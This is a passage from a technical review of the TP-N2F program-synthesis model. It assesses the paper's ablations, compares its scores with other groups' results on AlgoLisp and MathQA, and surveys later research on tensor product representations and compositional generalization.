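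TP-N2F also has more parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training) than the LSTM baseline, which could have explained its better scores. To check this, Chen and colleagues enlarged the baseline to a similar number of parameters, and its performance fell. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the better scores, but they give no figures, and a larger network often needs different training settings to do well. They describe two smaller experiments just as briefly. Performance declined slightly as the mapping network grew from one layer to two or three. Adding up the matrices of all the words worked better than binding only the final states of the encoder's two LSTMs.

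The paper omits the most informative experiment on TPRs, which would separate their effect from the other differences between the TPR and LSTM decoders. The TPR decoder produces a whole tuple at every step, so it generates a program of eight two-argument tuples in 8 steps, whereas a decoder that writes symbol by symbol needs at least 24. It also has a fixed place for the operation and for each argument, so it doesn't have to predict where a tuple ends. The LSTM decoder does, and one of its printed Lisp programs contains the steps `(- #13)` and `(+ #18)`, each of which lacks an argument.

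These advantages don't require unbinding. The Tuple-LSTM could still produce one tuple at a time if ordinary learned layers replaced the unbinding steps and computed the scores for the operation and each argument directly from $H$. If this decoder were combined with the TPR encoder and tested on the full AlgoLisp set, a score near 84 would mean that the decoder's benefit comes from producing whole tuples, while a score near 72, the TPR encoder's score with an LSTM decoder, would mean that it comes from unbinding. Chen and colleagues don't report such a model, so their ablations don't fully support their claim that the improvement is due to TPRs.

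SAPS also builds the structure of programs into its decoder, and it scores almost the same as TP-N2F without using tensor product representations (TPRs). This is indirect evidence that structured output matters more than TPRs do. But the two models differ in other ways, including that SAPS starts from word vectors pretrained on a huge collection of web text.

### Results from other groups

The TP-N2F paper lists a score of 61.0 for Seq2Tree, but this is the score without search. Polosukhin and Skidanov designed Seq2Tree, a network that writes a program as a tree, to guide a search through up to 100 candidate programs. The search stops at the first candidate that passes three of the problem's ten tests, and the other seven determine whether that program counts as correct. With search, Seq2Tree scored 85.8 on the full set, which is higher than TP-N2F's 84.02. The comparison is uneven because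 TP-N2F generates a single program without access to the tests. Still, Chen and colleagues' claim that TP-N2F outperforms all existing models on AlgoLisp is true at most of models that work without search.

*Learning to Infer Program Sketches* (Nye, Hewitt and colleagues, ICML 2019) reported an even stronger result a year before TP-N2F. Its system, SketchAdapt, uses an LSTM to write a program and may leave holes in the difficult parts. A search then fills the holes and checks the finished candidates against the examples. SketchAdapt scored 90.0 on the full set and 95.8 on the cleaned set, and the TP-N2F paper doesn't mention it.

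The comparison model of Nye and colleagues is more relevant to TPRs than SketchAdapt itself. It is an LSTM encoder-decoder with attention that writes the whole program without holes, and it scored 88.6 and 95.6. Unlike TP-N2F, it used a second LSTM to steer it away from ungrammatical programs and kept ten candidates in play instead of one. The LSTM baseline of Chen and colleagues scored 67.54 and 76.83, and a similar network by Polosukhin and Skidanov scored 54.1 on the full set. Scores for networks of broadly the same type thus differ by more than 34 points, depending on the networks' details and how many candidates they can try. A 16-point lead over one of them is weak evidence for TPRs by itself, so the case for TPRs depends mostly on the ablations.

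On MathQA, higher scores had been published by April 2020, three months before the ICML paper came out. *Graph-to-Tree Neural Networks for Learning Structured Input-Output Translation* (2020) describes a network that takes the grammatical structure of a problem as a graph and writes the solution as a tree. It scored 69.65, against 55.95 for TP-N2F and 58.36 for a plain sequence-to-sequence model. These numbers may not be comparable. Under the script Chen and colleagues used, even the reference programs get only about 70 percent of the answers right, so 69.65 would be almost perfect, and it seems more likely that the scoring differed.

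AlgoLisp soon stopped being much of a challenge. *CodeTrans* (2021) compared ten transformers on it by exact match. Nine beat Seq2Tree, and the best was a small model. *CodeTrans* calls the task easy and notes that the development and test sets are similar.

An independent reimplementation of TP-N2F on GitHub measures operation accuracy on MathQA, but its description gives no scores to compare with the original results.

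AI systems now handle far harder mathematics and programming than these two datasets contain. The TP-N2F paper claimed state-of-the-art results in 2020, although other groups had already published higher scores on both datasets under different conditions.

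## Whether the model generalizes by structure

Chen and colleagues found fillers, roles and operation vectors in the trained TP-N2F that make sense to a human reader, and credited the model with "significant structure learning ability". A 2022 article co-written by Smolensky goes further and presents TP-N2F as an example of improved compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. But handling new combinations is a different achievement from learning sensible categories or writing long programs, and neither paper reports testing TP-N2F on combinations missing from its training data.

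### What the fillers and roles came to stand for

To inspect the encoder, Chen and colleagues took a selection of questions, ignored all filler and role weights below 0.1, and noted which words shared a filler:

| Dataset | Filler | Words and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| AlgoLisp | 43 | decrement, decremented by, difference of |
| AlgoLisp | 105 | increment, add |
| AlgoLisp | 120 | what is, find |
| AlgoLisp | 146 | consider, given, you are given |
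| MathQA | 27 | positive integer, positive number, positive digits |

In the AlgoLisp questions, words with role 12 describe what the program has to compute, and words with role 3 describe the information it starts from. One question contains the word "a" twice with different meanings, and both occurrences have the same role but different fillers.

Grouping words by meaning is useful, but networks without TPRs do it too. In *Neurocompositional computing*, an article that argues for TPRs, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) point out that standard networks readily extend what they know about "lock" to "fasten", because the two words occur in similar contexts and so get similar vectors. Extending it to "lockable" is hard for these networks because it requires combining parts. Filler 43 is an example of the easy kind of generalization, between words with similar meanings.

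The roles are more relevant, since they are supposed to capture structure. But in all five AlgoLisp problems for which the paper prints a program, the given information comes first and the request last. A role that tracked only position in the sentence would therefore look much like one that tracked structure. Testing questions in the opposite order, such as "find the factorial of a, where a is a number", could distinguish between them.

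The two fillers for "a" also point to a weakness. The Filler-LSTM selects a filler based on the word and everything before it, so it can separate two meanings of one word, but it may also give a word a different filler in an unfamiliar context. The promise of TPRs depended on Kay having the same vector as subject and as object, and nothing in TP-N2F's encoder guarantees this.

For the decoder, Chen and colleagues averaged the unbinding vectors of each operation and grouped the averages with k-means, a clustering algorithm. With five clusters on MathQA, add, subtract, multiply and divide fall in one cluster, and operations for squares and volumes also fall together. With four on AlgoLisp, one cluster contains the string functions and another mixes sorting functions with functions that create new functions. They tried three to six clusters and judged the results by eye. K-means always returns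 the requested number of clusters, and they give no numerical score or comparison with the LSTM baseline's vectors, which might cluster just as well.

None of this shows that the model uses the categories to write its programs. An intervention could. In a problem with the phrase "decremented by", one could subtract filler 43 from the phrase's matrices and put filler 105 in its place,

$$T' = T - f_{43}\, r^\top + f_{105}\, r^\top ,$$

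make the same change in the sum, and see whether the program now adds instead of subtracting. The encoder's matrices are TPRs by construction, so this would have been easy to try, but Chen and colleagues report no intervention.

Smolensky and colleagues describe an edit of this kind in a standard network that turns simple English into commands for an imaginary robot. Paul Soulos and others subtracted the vector for "twice" from the encoding of "jump twice" and added the vector for "thrice", and the output changed from two jumps to three. Weaker evidence comes from the question-answering network of Palangi and others, which sometimes gave "Who" in the name "Dr. Who" the filler of a question word. When it did, a wrong answer of the corresponding kind was five times as likely.

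### The 55-step program

The longest program that Chen and colleagues print has 55 steps, and TP-N2F generated it without a mistake. The problem is to find the squared length of the line segment from $(a, m)$ to $(d, e)$, where $m$ is the number from 1 to $b$ that is largest when its digits are reversed, and $d$ is $c$ with its digits reversed. The program must compute $(a-d)^2 + (m-e)^2$.

Much of the length comes from repetition. The program squares a difference by computing it twice and multiplying the results, so the 7 steps for $a-d$ appear twice, as do the 19 steps for $m-e$. Two multiplications and one addition bring the total to 55. The 6-step block that reverses a number's digits occurs six times, accounting for 36 of those steps. References to earlier results have to change from copy to copy, so the first block ends with `(reduce #1 0 #4)` and the second with `(reduce #8 0 #11)`.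 Getting all of these references right is an achievement, but the program contains far fewer than 55 separate ideas.

The LSTM's program for the same problem has 31 steps. It puts a value in the wrong place, subtracting $e$ from the reversed digits of $c$ instead of from $m$. Structured vectors ought to help with this kind of mistake. But this is one problem from a list of cases that TP-N2F solved and the LSTM did not, so it doesn't show how often either model makes such mistakes.

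Generating a long program does not by itself show compositional generalization either. AlgoLisp's test programs are all new to the model, but a new program may differ from one in the training set by a single symbol. Chen and colleagues used the datasets' ordinary test sets. They did not hold out particular combinations of functions, or train on short programs and test on long ones.

### The model as PROGNET

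Smolensky and colleagues call the model PROGNET and include it in a figure with the phrase "improved compositional generalization over previous models" in its caption. The figure shows the 55-step program and a chart comparing the model with an LSTM and with the versions that use TPRs on only one side. The chart appears to show the 2020 ablation results, which come from the ordinary test set.

Smolensky and colleagues base their argument on inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a network to learn some solutions more easily than others. Earlier models have to learn that the symbols of a program form commands, whereas PROGNET's design builds this in. The researchers say this enabled the model to set new records on both tasks and to write programs of up to 55 commands perfectly.

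The argument is a plausible explanation of the scores. It gives less reason to expect the model to handle new combinations, because a model can represent each command as an operation and its arguments and still choose the wrong commands for an unfamiliar sentence. The 2020 experiments also did not separate the effect of unbinding from the effect of producing whole commands.

In the same article's limitations section, Smolensky and colleagues concede that although TPRs keep a symbol separate from its position, nothing in this generation of models pushes them to learn processing that uses the separation. They leave that to a future generation of models.

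### Tests that withheld combinations

The 2022 article includes a direct test of compositional generalization, but on networks other than TP-N2F. The task is to copy a sequence of five digits. Smolensky and colleagues removed from the training data every sequence in which any digit matched its position, such as a 1 in the first position or a 2 in the second. To copy 3, 9, 7, 4, 7 correctly, a network then has to put a 4 in the fourth position, where no 4 appeared during training.

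They trained each of three networks 100 times and counted how many of the trained networks copied every possible sequence correctly. None of the LSTMs did, compared with about a third of the ordinary Transformers, the attention-based design behind today's language models, and over two thirds of the Transformers with added TPRs. The LSTMs had learned an accidental pattern in the training data as a rule, so they tended to swap neighboring digits, for example writing 3, 9, 4, 7, 7, which keeps the 4 out of the fourth position.

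This is good evidence that TPRs can help, at least on a very simple task. But the ordinary Transformers also lost little accuracy on sequences with several digits in unfamiliar positions, so much of the improvement over the LSTM did not require TPRs. TP-N2F processes its TPRs with LSTMs, and the copying test did not include a model that combines the two.

The story-reading network of Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) was given a more varied test, with several types of questions, such as how many objects a character is holding. During training, some characters' names appeared in only a fraction of the question types, but the network was then tested on all types for those characters. Smolensky and colleagues report that it beat the previous best system, and that its lead grew as that fraction shrank. One would expect this if the network had learned to treat a name as a filler that can go anywhere.

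TPRs do not always bring an advantage. TP-Reasoner, another TPR model that members of the TP-N2F group presented in 2020, only matched its baselines.

### Operations that respect the structure

Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. Earlier TPR models, among them TP-N2F, used structured vectors but processed them with black-box networks, which are free to ignore the structure. (The objection fits the story-reading network less well, since it has built-in operations for storing and retrieving facts.)

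TP-N2F's mapping layer may not handle a new combination of familiar fillers and roles. With two fillers, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two roles that have the same vectors, each of the four possible bindings is a matrix with a 1 in a different cell and zeros elsewhere. The layer treats the matrix as a flat list and has separate weights for every cell. If the training data contain only three of the four bindings, the weights for the fourth cell get no training. The fourth binding still has a valid TPR, but the layer hasn't learned how to map it. Real filler and role vectors overlap more than these do, so some learning will carry over to new bindings, but it won't necessarily be correct for them.

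Soulos and colleagues instead built the operations in. Their model, the Differentiable Tree Machine, represents a tree as a TPR with a role for every position. It has three fixed operations, borrowed from Lisp: take the left branch, take the right branch, and join two trees under a new root. Let 0 stand for a step to the left and 1 for a step to the right, so that $r_{01}$ is the role of the left child's right child. The role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which makes each one its own unbinding vector. Taking the left branch is then

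$$\text{left}(T) = \sum_x (T\, r_{0x})\, r_x^\top .$$

For every position $x$, the formula unbinds the filler at position $0x$ and binds it again one level higher. The operation's weights don't depend on the fillers, so the operation works equally well for a word the model has never seen. A small Transformer learns only which operation to apply to which tree at each step.

They trained the model on 10,000 examples per task and tested it on adjectives it had never seen, and separately on longer strings of adjectives and new tree positions. They compared it with an LSTM, a Transformer and two networks designed for trees. Scores are percentages, and the right-hand columns give the best score among these four.

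| Task | Tree Machine, new words | Tree Machine, new structures | Best other, new words | Best other, new structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentences and logical form | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Passive sentences and logical form | 100 | 100 | 0 | 19 |
| Active or passive to logical form | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Extracting part of a tree | 94 | 93 | 66 | 74 |

On ordinary test examples, the four other models scored 99 or 100 percent on every task. A model can therefore score high on a standard test set and still fail completely on new combinations. TP-N2F has been tested only on standard test sets.

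Soulos and colleagues also let the model learn its tree operations instead of fixing them in advance. On the first task, accuracy on new words stayed at 99 percent, because even the learned operations could act only on roles. But accuracy on new structures fell from 100 to 35 percent. To generalize to new structures, the model needed both TPRs and operations that treat every position consistently.

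The Tree Machine's design limits it to a narrow range of tasks. Its inputs and outputs must both be trees with a shared vocabulary, and their maximum depth must be fixed in advance. Word problems in plain English don't come in this form, so the Tree Machine could not simply replace TP-N2F.

A more recent design builds binding and unbinding into attention. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, gave networks two objects and had them produce a copy of the first with one property, such as color, taken from the second. In one version, red squares never appeared in training. A single layer of TPR-Attention had a lower error on red squares than a layer of ordinary attention or a simple residual network, including in a harder setting where two properties interact. But the objects were already divided into shape, color, size and position, so the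 experiment doesn't test whether a network can find the parts of a problem in raw English, as TP-N2F must.

### Structure in networks not designed for it

Researchers have also recently studied whether ordinary networks develop TPRs on their own. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied OthelloGPT, a Transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had read the state of the board from its internal vectors with 192 linear probes, one for each pairing of the 64 squares with three states (empty, own piece, opponent's piece). Lee and colleagues replaced these with a probe that has one vector per square, one per state, and a learned map that turns the network's vector into a binding matrix. It reached the same 99 percent accuracy with 42 percent fewer parameters.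 When they changed a square's state in the binding matrix and carried the change back into the network, its predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require.

In a control experiment that bears directly on TP-N2F, Lee and colleagues gave every pairing of square and state its own random vector, so that the pairings had no common parts. They trained the same kind of probe on sums of these vectors, and it also reached 99 percent. Unbinding can therefore succeed even without shared structure. The proof about TP-N2F's decoder is weak for the same reason. Lee and colleagues found better evidence of structure in OthelloGPT, where the vectors for neighboring squares were more alike than in the controls, but they do not claim that the network itself uses TPRs.

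McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, make a stronger claim for a wider range of networks. Like Zhang and McCoy, they replaced a network's internal vectors with ones rebuilt from fixed filler and role vectors. The method worked on small networks of several types and on seven large language models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, replacing the vectors for the input lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar.

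They also ran the kind of intervention that is missing for TP-N2F. In the Python task, they edited the vectors to change which function a line of code calls, and the model gave the new function's output 95 percent of the time. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic expression worked 98 percent of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90 percent. The small networks included GRUs, which are close relatives of the LSTM. The LSTM baseline that TP-N2F beat may therefore have learned TPR structure too, although it wasn't designed to.

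These findings are about what trained networks do. Smolensky and others had approached the question from theory in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). McCoy and colleagues say that work demonstrates that a Transformer could achieve in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, by processing TPRs.

Networks often fail on new combinations, which is puzzling if TPR structure is so common. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that were trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made errors when it appeared as the object. They suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations it has encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector per word. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen",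 but if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, the system could not have learned a suitable vector for it. By this reasoning, even if TP-N2F's vectors could be rebuilt from fixed parts, that would not show that the model can handle new problems.

Structure and generalization are related, however. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) describes experiments with artificial commands like "jump twice". The measure of structure was how well a phrase's vector can be derived from the vectors of its parts. In experiments with noisy training data, this measure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Training the networks to make the vectors of modifiers more regular also raised that accuracy.
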